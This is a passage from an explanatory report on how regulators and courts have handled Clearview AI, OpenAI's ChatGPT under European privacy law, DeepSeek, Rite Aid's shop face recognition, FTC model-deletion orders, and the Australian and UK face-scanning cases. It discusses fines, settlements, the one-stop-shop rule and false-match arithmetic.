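Regulators have tried several ways to increase the pressure. France's order carried a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and the CNIL used this rate to calculate the extra €5.2 million. But a company that ignores a €20 million fine can as easily ignore one of €25.2 million. TechSpot's *UK privacy watchdog fines Clearview £7.5 million and orders database purge* made the same point about the ICO's statement that it could issue more fines if Clearview did not comply.

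When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authority would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable for knowing about the violations and failing to stop them. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue Clearview and its managers under criminal law. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so.

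Personal liability is a better threat than another corporate fine, since an executive may want to travel to Europe even if the company never does business there. But it is still a weak threat against executives who can stay out of Europe. A criminal complaint is also only a request to investigate, and prosecutors may not bring charges.

Australia's privacy commissioner said in August 2024 that further action against Clearview was not warranted, although the regulator's order remained in force after the company withdrew its challenge. In Canada, a British Columbia court upheld that province's order in December 2024, and Clearview was still fighting in a Canadian appeal court in October 2025, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech site Lupa, called the Clearview case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and said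 it was going badly. That seems right, though the weakness is in collecting fines from abroad, not in the GDPR's rules on personal data.

### What Illinois did differently

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, long before Clearview existed. The law deals specifically with fingerprints, face geometry and similar data. A private company must get a person's written consent before collecting such data, and may not sell or otherwise profit from it. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue without waiting for a regulator. A court can order the company to stop and award $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or the person's actual losses if they are higher.

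Fixed damages matter because a person whose face is in a database usually can't show that she lost money. They have made the Illinois law expensive for large technology companies. Facebook settled a case for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law in May 2020 and settled two years later. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving US private companies access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results and, for five years, deny database access to all customers in Illinois, including the police. It may still sell to other government agencies and their contractors, and it said it would sell private companies its face-matching algorithm without the database.

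The settlement is the most useful restriction anyone has won against Clearview, but the company had told a court in 2020 that it was already dropping its private customers, so the settlement may mostly have made that decision permanent. It also did not restrict the company's main business.

Illinois had an advantage over the Europeans because Clearview could not ignore an American court. The company's behaviour in other states suggests that this mattered at least as much as having a special law. Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out scheme to California and Virginia to comply with newer privacy statutes there, which cover consumer data in general. But when people from California, New York and Virginia sued Clearview under older general laws, on matters such as unfair competition and the commercial use of someone's picture, the judges found their claims "novel and untested" and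 much weaker than those from Illinois.

### Paying victims in shares

Those claims were part of several class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The first federal case began in January 2020, days after the *New York Times* exposed what Clearview was doing. Courts combined eleven cases in Chicago, which together covered almost anyone in the United States whose face had appeared online.

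At $1,000 each, a million people in Illinois would be entitled to $1 billion, more than four times what Clearview was worth. The law has since become slightly less severe. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a person can now recover damages only once, not for every scan, and that this also applies to cases pending when Illinois changed the law. Even with this limit, Clearview could not have paid. A win for the plaintiffs at trial would probably have bankrupted the company, and other creditors would have been paid before the victims.

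The two sides therefore agreed in 2023 that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth an estimated $51.75 million. The class would be paid if Clearview listed on the stock market, merged or was sold. If none of these happened, a retired judge appointed to look after the class's interests could sell the stake to an investor, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, as long as he did so by 30 September 2027. Claimants from Illinois would each get ten shares of the fund, those from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and those from anywhere else would get one.

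The lawyers were to take 39.1%. At the estimated value, that would have left about $31.5 million for an expected 65,000 to 125,000 claimants, or an average of roughly $250 to $480 each. Clearview did not have to change anything about its business.

All eight of the original class representatives refused to agree to the deal, so the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Twenty-three state and district attorneys general also opposed it. The consumer group Public Citizen, which handled the appeal for two objectors, argued that the deal forced people to endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would profit only if Clearview did well. The district court approved the deal anyway in March 2025.

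On 13 July 2026 an appeal court, the Seventh Circuit, cancelled that approval because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. Everyone who approved the split came from a state whose residents would get more. The ruling was narrower than the objectors wanted. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity, because an uncertain stake was better than a claim against a bankrupt company. Nor did they object to leaving Clearview's business model intact, because they thought legislators should decide whether a business like that should exist.

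The parties can now negotiate again and may reach much the same deal, as long as the people from other states have their own representative and lawyer. The class has received nothing nearly seven years after the first lawsuit.

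## ChatGPT and European privacy law

European regulators have had more effect by stepping in early than by imposing fines. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 because OpenAI had opened an office in Europe and Ireland had become responsible for the company in the meantime. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Clearview AI has also avoided paying European fines, in its case because it has no office in Europe.

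### Four weeks offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards may also have leaked. The fault lasted nine hours and potentially affected 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision in the case.

The leak was small, but it led the Garante to examine the whole product. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it trained its models on their data and had no evident legal basis for doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people and that nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI then took the service offline in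 Italy.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April, and it announced the decision the next day in a press release, *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to explain the training and let people object to it, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to correct false information about individuals or, if that was technically impossible, delete it. It could no longer treat its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan for verifying ages, and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

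Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back on 28 April, when OpenAI said it had met the conditions. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had published a new privacy notice and a form for objections, and had also given some of the extra information to users outside Europe.

Some of these changes were weaker than they sound. The age gate asked new users for their date of birth, so a ten-year-old could get past it by lying. OpenAI did not tell the Garante until September that it had chosen a company, Yoti, to check ages from identity documents or selfies. OpenAI was also still working out how to correct false statements. It later told the Garante that it either retrained the model to fix an error or filtered the answer so that the information no longer appeared.

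Even so, few privacy orders have changed a product as quickly as Italy's did. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time, and OpenAI was eager to get them back. A company has more reason to settle within weeks when its product is blocked than when it faces a fine it can contest in court.

### What the Garante found

The final decision took another year and a half. The Garante sent OpenAI two rounds of questions, charged it on 26 January 2024 and held a hearing in April. In its decision of 2 November, it found five breaches.

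| Finding | Fine |
|---|---|
| OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT | €9 million for this and the next two findings |
| Its privacy notice did not explain the training and existed only in English | Included above |
| It had no system for checking users' ages or parents' permission | Included above |
| It did not report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | €320,000 |
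| It did not run the publicity campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |

The first finding is narrower than it looks. OpenAI said it had always relied on legitimate interests, but it did not complete the first draft of the balancing assessment this requires until 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI also argued that the GDPR began to apply only when Europeans discovered ChatGPT and started using it. The Garante answered that a company that puts a free service online worldwide is offering it to Europeans from the first day.

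On transparency, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents it had published since 2016. The Garante thought it very unlikely that an ordinary user would look for them. People who had never used ChatGPT, but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web, had even less reason to look.

The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify copying a large part of the web to train a chatbot. It regarded that as a continuing matter and referred it to Ireland, along with the question of whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. These are the two questions specific to generative AI. The fine would not have settled either of them even if it had stood, because it was for what OpenAI had failed to write down, explain, check or report.

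More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's handling of the publicity campaign. The company had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers.

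The €15 million fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, against a legal maximum of 4%. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half within 60 days, but it went to court, which automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. Unlike the authorities that fined Clearview, the Garante could therefore be sure of collecting the fine if it won.

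### How an Irish office ended the case

Every data protection authority in the EU has broadly the same powers, so a company with customers in all member states could face an investigation in each. The GDPR addresses this through the one-stop-shop. If a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority leads its cross-border cases. The lead authority investigates and shows its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles the dispute. In a case about WhatsApp, for example, the board made Ireland's authority impose a much higher fine than it had planned (PPC Land, 2026).

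Like Clearview, OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each country could act against it separately. OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The recognition came 20 days after the Garante brought its charges and almost nine months before the Garante ruled on them.

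The GDPR does not specify what should happen to a case when a company acquires an establishment partway through. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, so it had sent the continuing matters to Ireland and kept the five breaches that had ended. In support, it cited the board's statement that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing breaches.

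The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this argument and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the judgment as number 4153/2026. Her reasons became public on 28 May. She read "mainly" as a remark about probability, since a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. She also objected in principle to the Garante's distinction. If a regulator's power depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the regulator could act at all. The distinction would also split cases between two authorities, as had happened here, where other countries' authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

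OpenAI won on the first of its ten grounds of appeal, which concerned who should have judged the case. The judge did not rule on the other nine, which included the legal basis for training, the age checks and the size of the fine. WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that its client had prevailed in a landmark case.

The Garante lost the case partly because it was slow. Under the court's reasoning, this objection would not have applied to a final decision made before 15 February 2024, ten and a half months after the Garante's emergency order. The ruling still leaves room for such emergency orders, since the GDPR lets any authority concerned take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months, even if another authority has the lead.

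### Changing regulator in mid-case

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the lawyers Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga (2026) criticised the ruling in detail. They pointed out that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot punish OpenAI for what it did before it had one, no other authority can either.

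They illustrated the risk with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company that has no EU establishment and faces investigations by about a dozen European authorities. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open a genuine subsidiary in a country of its choice, have it recognised a month before the first fine, and end every pending case at once.

There is little evidence that OpenAI planned anything like this. It incorporated its Irish company six days before the emergency order, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* did interpret the February 2024 switch as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. But the ruling would apply equally to a company that moved only for that reason.

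Such a company might well choose Ireland. PPC Land reports that, according to the privacy group noyb, Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large technology companies, because most are under appeal.

The argument for the ruling is that a company needs one regulator, because several may give it orders that it cannot obey at the same time. Italy might require one kind of age check and France another. Authorities also duplicate a lot of work when none of them has the lead, as they did in the Clearview cases. The EDPB chose the date of the final decision as the cut-off because it is easy to identify and makes it less likely that two authorities, or none, will think they are in charge. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) assumes that Ireland will now take up the alleged breaches, so that the file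 "merely changes hands".

This defence is strong for orders about how a company must run its product in future, but much weaker for fines over conduct that has ended. A penalty for what OpenAI failed to tell Italians in the winter of 2022 cannot conflict with an Irish order about what it must tell them now. The Garante's division of the work made more practical sense, though the judge may have read the 2019 opinion correctly. Legislators could solve the problem by letting an authority finish any case about past conduct that it opened before the company had a lead authority. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide what the present rules mean.

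The Garante could take the case to Italy's supreme court but does not appear to have announced an appeal. Ireland does not appear to have announced a formal inquiry into the launch of ChatGPT either. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that the commission has handled at least one complaint about OpenAI, from the Netherlands, which was settled amicably in May 2025.

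### Pressure without fines

Christakis summed up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors" in the title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023, and the EDPB had set up a taskforce to coordinate them. Shortly after the Italian fine, an official from another country told Christakis that that country's decision was ready and would appear imminently. By March 2026, no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

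Christakis's count is fair but covers only the launch of ChatGPT, so it leaves out, for instance, the Garante's fine against the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. He also credits regulators with results they got without a fine, and the best examples come from Ireland.

In June 2024 the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's answers. Christakis thinks the new plan "bore little resemblance" to the original.

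Meta still trains on people's posts without asking for their consent, and it includes anyone who misses the notice or doesn't object. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer group's urgent request to stop the training, accepting provisionally that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had won a delay and a better opt-out, which gave some benefit to the people who used it.

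The social network X had already started using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, when the DPC went to the Irish High Court in August 2024. This was the first time a lead authority had used its urgent court powers against an AI developer. X agreed within days to suspend the processing and made that commitment permanent in September, but it covered only posts processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The DPC later opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok (Quinn, *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI 'Data Grab'*). In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, about sexualised images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

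Intervening early over training data can achieve more than a large fine three years later, because it is hard to remove somebody's posts from a model once it has been trained on them. Agreements also tend to last, because they leave the company no decision to appeal against. Contested fines have held up less well. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. It largely accepted that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault.

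The drawback is that nobody outside the negotiations learns where the legal limits are. Meta found out what the DPC would tolerate from it, but a smaller developer that wants to train on public posts still has no final decision to consult.

### What the EDPB says about training

The nearest substitute is Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC requested during the Meta pause and the EDPB adopted in December 2024. It gives national authorities guidance on applying the GDPR to AI models.

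The board accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train a model, but only if they pass the usual three-part test. A developer that could achieve its purpose with less personal data, or none, fails the test because it does not need the data.

Whether people's rights outweigh the developer's interest depends largely on how those people can reasonably expect their information to be used. Authorities should look at whether the information was public, where the developer found it, what relationship the person has with the developer, and whether the person knows the information is online. Describing the training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create a reasonable expectation of it. A developer can strengthen its case with safeguards, such as leaving out sensitive websites, removing names, or giving everyone an unconditional right to object before training starts.

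The opinion also addresses whether a finished model contains personal data. At its hearing in Italy, OpenAI had argued that its model consisted of numbers and code that predict the next word, and was not a database. The EDPB did not accept this argument for all models. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set, or get it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to assess each model separately.

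That answer matters if the developer collected the training data unlawfully. The board described three situations.

- The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data. The authority must decide in each case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
- Another company deploys the model. It should first have made a suitable check of how the developer built it, including whether a court or regulator has found a breach.
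- The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model itself, and the original breach does not make its later use unlawful.

An authority can still punish the original collection in all three situations. It can order the developer to delete the unlawfully collected data or, if that is proportionate, the whole model. But a developer that collects data unlawfully and then anonymises its model well may keep most of what it gained. This is a sensible result for the people whose data was collected, because the model no longer puts them at risk, but it does little to deter unlawful collection.

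Christakis calls the opinion the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. It gives authorities a common list of questions but leaves nearly all the answers to individual cases, which they have hardly begun to decide. The questions may change before they do, because the European Commission has proposed adding rules on legitimate interests and AI training to the GDPR, according to PPC Land.

### DeepSeek, and ChatGPT outside Europe

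The Garante used its emergency power again on 30 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide. The Chinese companies behind it had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The order was still in force in March 2026, and Christakis describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

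OpenAI had negotiated ChatGPT's return to Italy within a month. The Garante's first move was much the same against OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the outcomes differed because of the companies' attitudes to the regulator. DeepSeek was later willing to make commitments to Italy's competition authority about warning users of false answers, so it can deal with Italian regulators when it wants to.

Outside Europe, regulators investigated ChatGPT under their general privacy laws. Canada's federal commissioner opened a case in April 2023, and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it in May. A joint investigation avoids some of the duplication in the Clearview cases without leaving the decision to one authority. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive data without permission and told it to explain in Japanese how it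 used people's data.

In July 2023, four months after the leak that prompted the Italian case, South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to report it within 24 hours. The leak had affected 687 people in South Korea and 440 in Italy. The Korean regulator was 15 months faster than the Garante, but its fine was worth only about $3,000.

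## Face recognition in shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees searched some of the customers it flagged, told others to leave and sometimes called the police. In December 2023 the FTC charged Rite Aid with unfair practices, and the company settled. The victims had not bought an AI product and no advertisement had misled them, so the FTC could not rely on the deception theory it has used against sellers of AI.

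### From the watchlist to the shop floor

According to the FTC's (2023) complaint to a federal court in Pennsylvania, Rite Aid's face recognition system used a watchlist of people the company believed had committed or attempted crimes in its shops, plus some from police notices. The pictures came from security footage, employees' phones and sometimes driving licences. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

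Cameras captured the face of every customer who came in, and software compared it with the list. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees got a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the score. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

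Employees were supposed to check a match by calling out the person's name, but by July 2020 most entries on the list had no name. Under Rite Aid's policy, employees were to receive an hour or two of training, but the company rarely checked that anyone had received it, and the materials covered false matches little or not at all. When their instructions for an alert were only to observe a customer and offer service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

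Rite Aid never asked its first supplier for accuracy tests, even though the supplier had disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications in the contract. It did not measure false matches during its pilot, and it switched to a second supplier, again without asking for accuracy tests. An internal presentation for expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

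Because Rite Aid did not track its errors, the FTC had to look for alerts that were unlikely to be right. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the matched picture. More than 2,000 alerts placed the same person in distant locations within an implausibly short time. One picture set off over 900 alerts at more than 130 shops in five days. Another, from the Bronx, set off over 1,000, almost all of them around Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the Bronx picture's alerts, and all the recorded outcomes were "Bad Match".

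Black, Asian and Latino customers were more likely to shop at a Rite Aid that used face recognition. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of those with face recognition were. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, as were alerts for entries with typically female names. This is only indirect evidence of a higher error rate, since Rite Aid never measured errors by race or sex. But some mistakes were obvious. In one shop, employees called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave because the system had matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

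### Why most alerts can be wrong

A system can be right about nearly every shopper and still produce mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical example, a chain scans 1,000,000 faces, 100 of them belonging to people on its watchlist. The system flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, producing 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

- Correct alerts: 90% of 100 is 90.
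- False alerts: 0.1% of 999,900 is about 1,000.

About 1,000 of the 1,090 alerts (92%) are therefore false, even though the system wrongly flags only 0.1% of shoppers who are not on the list. Almost no shoppers are on the list, so that small error rate applies to a very large number of people.

Testing matters because nobody can tell from the alerts alone whether the error rate is 0.1% or worse. At 1%, the same chain would get about 10,000 false alerts for its 90 correct ones. A supplier's laboratory result is not enough, since Rite Aid's cameras often took blurry pictures and worked poorly when the daylight changed. Each picture added to the list also gives an innocent shopper another chance of being mistaken for someone on it, so Rite Aid's drive for more entries probably made false matches more frequent.

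Human checks can remove many of the remaining errors. If trained employees in the example compared the two pictures, rejected nine out of ten false alerts and kept all the correct ones, they would be left with about 100 false alerts and 90 correct ones. They would still be wrong more than half the time, so they should ask for identification before accusing anyone. Untrained employees who treated every alert as proof would confront about 1,000 innocent people to find 90 suspects. This arithmetic supports the FTC's claim that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to think any given alert was likely to be accurate.

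### How the facts fit the unfairness test

Under the unfairness test, the FTC considers injury to consumers, whether they could have avoided it, and any benefits of the practice. The FTC has traditionally not treated emotional distress alone as sufficient injury, so it mattered that Rite Aid's employees also searched people, accused them in front of their families and stopped them from buying medicines. Employees once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Her mother missed work because the girl was so upset.

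Customers could not avoid the injury because they did not know about the system. Rite Aid put up no notices about it and told employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Even a customer who knew about it could not have predicted that her face would resemble a stranger's.

The complaint is weakest on benefits. The FTC asserts in one sentence that they do not outweigh the harm, and does not estimate how much theft the system prevented. But it charged Rite Aid with using face recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to prevent harm, not with using it at all. The comparison is therefore between the harm and whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping the tests and training, which was probably just some money and time, since employees who chase false alerts do not catch more thieves.

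No judge ruled on the FTC's allegations, and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them. In a statement carried by TribLive, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops. That description is hard to reconcile with the FTC's claim that the system ran for about eight years in hundreds of shops.

### The order and what it changed

The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in March 2024. It barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online sales for five years. If the company wanted to use it after that, or any other automated biometric surveillance in the meantime, it had to introduce safeguards:

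- test the system before use and every year, in conditions like those in its shops, and measure whether errors vary by race, sex, age or disability;
- train the operators every year and record whether each alert was wrong and what they did about it;
- review the watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more false alerts;
- post notices in its shops, and generally tell people when it adds them to the list or takes harmful action against them;
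- confirm each complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30;
- stop using the system if it lacks scientific evidence of accuracy or cannot promptly eliminate a risk of substantial harm.

These terms address the failures in the complaint almost point by point, and other retailers can use them as a checklist, but Rite Aid itself will never apply them. It had stopped using face recognition in 2020, which the FTC says it did only after learning that press coverage was imminent. The company was already bankrupt when it settled, and Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, reported that its last 89 shops had shut by October 2025, when the ban still had more than three years to run.

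The FTC's order against Rite Aid imposed no fine and required no refunds, although the agency also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order on data security. The new order also did not require Rite Aid to find the customers its employees had wrongly accused.

The case still went better than most. Rite Aid was an American company, so it could not dispute the FTC's authority or stay out of its reach, as Clearview AI has done with European regulators. The system was secret, but a customer accused of theft knows that something has gone wrong and can complain. The FTC could also point to particular victims and to thousands of bad matches that employees had logged. It had no comparable evidence of harm when it charged Rytr over AI-generated reviews.

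### Deleting the model as well as the data

The FTC gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos it had used for face recognition, and any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion. A company that has to delete only the data can keep whatever it built from them. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) recounts that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the remedy to making a dishonest seller give up its profits.

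The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, turned on face recognition for most users without asking, gave them no way to turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology. The app was defunct by the time the company settled in January 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photo App Settles With FTC Over Data Used for Face Recognition* (2021). An order to delete only the photos would have had little effect on the company, because it no longer needed them.

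The law firm Perkins Coie knew of no earlier FTC settlement that required model deletion. It also noted that none of the charges was about how Everalbum had trained its models. Because Everalbum settled, the case does not prove that the FTC could persuade a court to order model deletion.

The FTC required model deletion again in 2022, in a case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight management app for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent, which breaks a specific federal law, so they also paid a $1.5 million penalty. Both Republicans and Democrats supported model deletion at that point. The FTC first negotiated it under Republican chairman Joseph Simons, and the commissioners voted unanimously to bring the WW case.

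All three companies had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that they had deleted the models. Everalbum and WW had 90 days. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* let Everalbum keep material it needed for litigation or another legal duty, but the company had to explain what it was keeping and delete it once the duty ended. Neither Everalbum nor Rite Aid had to let an independent expert verify the deletion. The FTC can demand records, but it relies largely on executives' fear of lying under oath.

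These orders are worded very broadly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW could keep a child's data if a parent later consented, but it had to delete any model developed even partly with data from children using Kurbo, with no such exception. Read literally, the order required WW to delete a model even if every parent had since consented.

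That breadth is manageable for a small model with one purpose, but much harder to justify for a large one. If a developer trained a chatbot on data from thousands of sources and obtained one of them unlawfully, "in whole or in part" would require it to delete the whole model. The developer cannot remove only the part that came from the unlawful data, because training spreads each document's influence across the model's internal numbers. It could train a new model without the data, which may be extremely expensive, or try to remove the data's influence from the old one, which is difficult to verify. If it has already published the model, other people will have copies. It may also have used the model's answers to train a successor, and a regulator would have to decide whether to require the deletion of that model too.

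A regulator is unlikely to order the destruction of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over a small share of its training data. Large developers know this, so the threat is weakest against the companies that collect the most data. A more realistic order would make the developer leave the data at issue out of its next model and pay for what it gained in the meantime.

Model deletion also works less well against a company that bought its AI from someone else. Rite Aid had to tell its suppliers to delete customers' pictures and any models derived from them, and it had to demand written confirmation. The order does not specify what should happen if a supplier refuses.

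### Bunnings and Kmart

Australian privacy law limits when a shop may scan everyone's face. A company generally needs consent to collect biometric data for identification, unless an exception applies, such as one for dealing with serious threats or unlawful activity. An accurate and well-tested system might have spared Rite Aid the FTC's charge, but it would not by itself satisfy Australian law.

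In 2022 the consumer group CHOICE revealed that several retailers were scanning their customers' faces. This prompted the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), to investigate, according to CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*. In November 2024 Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against the hardware chain Bunnings, which had used face recognition in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021 to identify people it considered dangerous or dishonest. She found that customers had not consented, that signs were unclear or missing, that training and policies were inadequate, and that scanning everybody was disproportionate.

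On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the most important of these findings. It held that Bunnings did not need consent, because face recognition was a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders (Bright Law's *Case note* explains the exception). The law firm Gadens, in *Facial recognition technology on trial*, attributes the result to Bunnings' evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft.

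The tribunal upheld the commissioner's findings about openness. According to the OAIC, Bunnings had not properly told customers what it was doing, and it should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the privacy risks. The tribunal agreed with the commissioner that Bunnings had broken the law, but not that it was barred from scanning customers' faces.

The title of Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* states the critics' fear. That fear is partly justified, since many large retailers could produce evidence of violent customers. But Law Society Journal's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* points out that the tribunal kept the commissioner's demanding legal test and disagreed with her mainly about the facts. A shop with less serious problems than Bunnings could still fail that test.

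Kmart scanned customers' faces at entrances and return counters from June 2020 to July 2022 to detect refund fraud. In August 2025 Australia's privacy commissioner accepted that the system may have been effective and convenient, but found that this did not make it necessary to collect facial data from everyone who came in. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia privacy commissioner finds Kmart broke privacy laws with facial recognition* puts the number of people affected at "tens or hundreds of thousands".

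Kmart said it was considering an appeal. Its owner, Wesfarmers, told iTnews that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025 (*Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). Kmart had switched the system off two years before this period began, so the rise is weak evidence that face recognition had been preventing such incidents.

The OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) required the company to publish a statement, keep the data for a period afterwards and then destroy it. This is slower than the 45 days the FTC gave Rite Aid, but it helps victims, who may need the data as evidence for a complaint. Neither Australian ruling included a fine.

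The OAIC has since rewritten its guidance for shops to follow the Bunnings decision. Australian retailers now have a tribunal's reasoning about when they can scan faces, which is more guidance than American retailers got from the Rite Aid settlement. But the tribunal ruled more than four years after the period the case covered.

### Serco's attendance checks

In a simpler case in February 2024, the UK's ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to record when employees came to work. The system covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 centres.

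Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when it could have used identity cards or fobs. If employees lend each other their cards, a manager can deal with that without scanning everyone's face. Serco had also not offered its employees a clear alternative, and people rarely feel free to refuse a request from their employer.

The ICO gave Serco three months to destroy any biometric data that the law did not require it to keep, but did not fine the company. Serco said it would comply. It was still using its scanners daily when the ICO acted, whereas Rite Aid and Kmart had switched off their systems years before the regulators ruled against them.

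## Software that scores workers, job applicants and borrowers

A person whom software scores badly may not know it, unlike a shopper wrongly accused of theft. A delivery rider gets fewer shifts, a job applicant hears nothing back, a borrower pays more interest, and each may blame bad luck.

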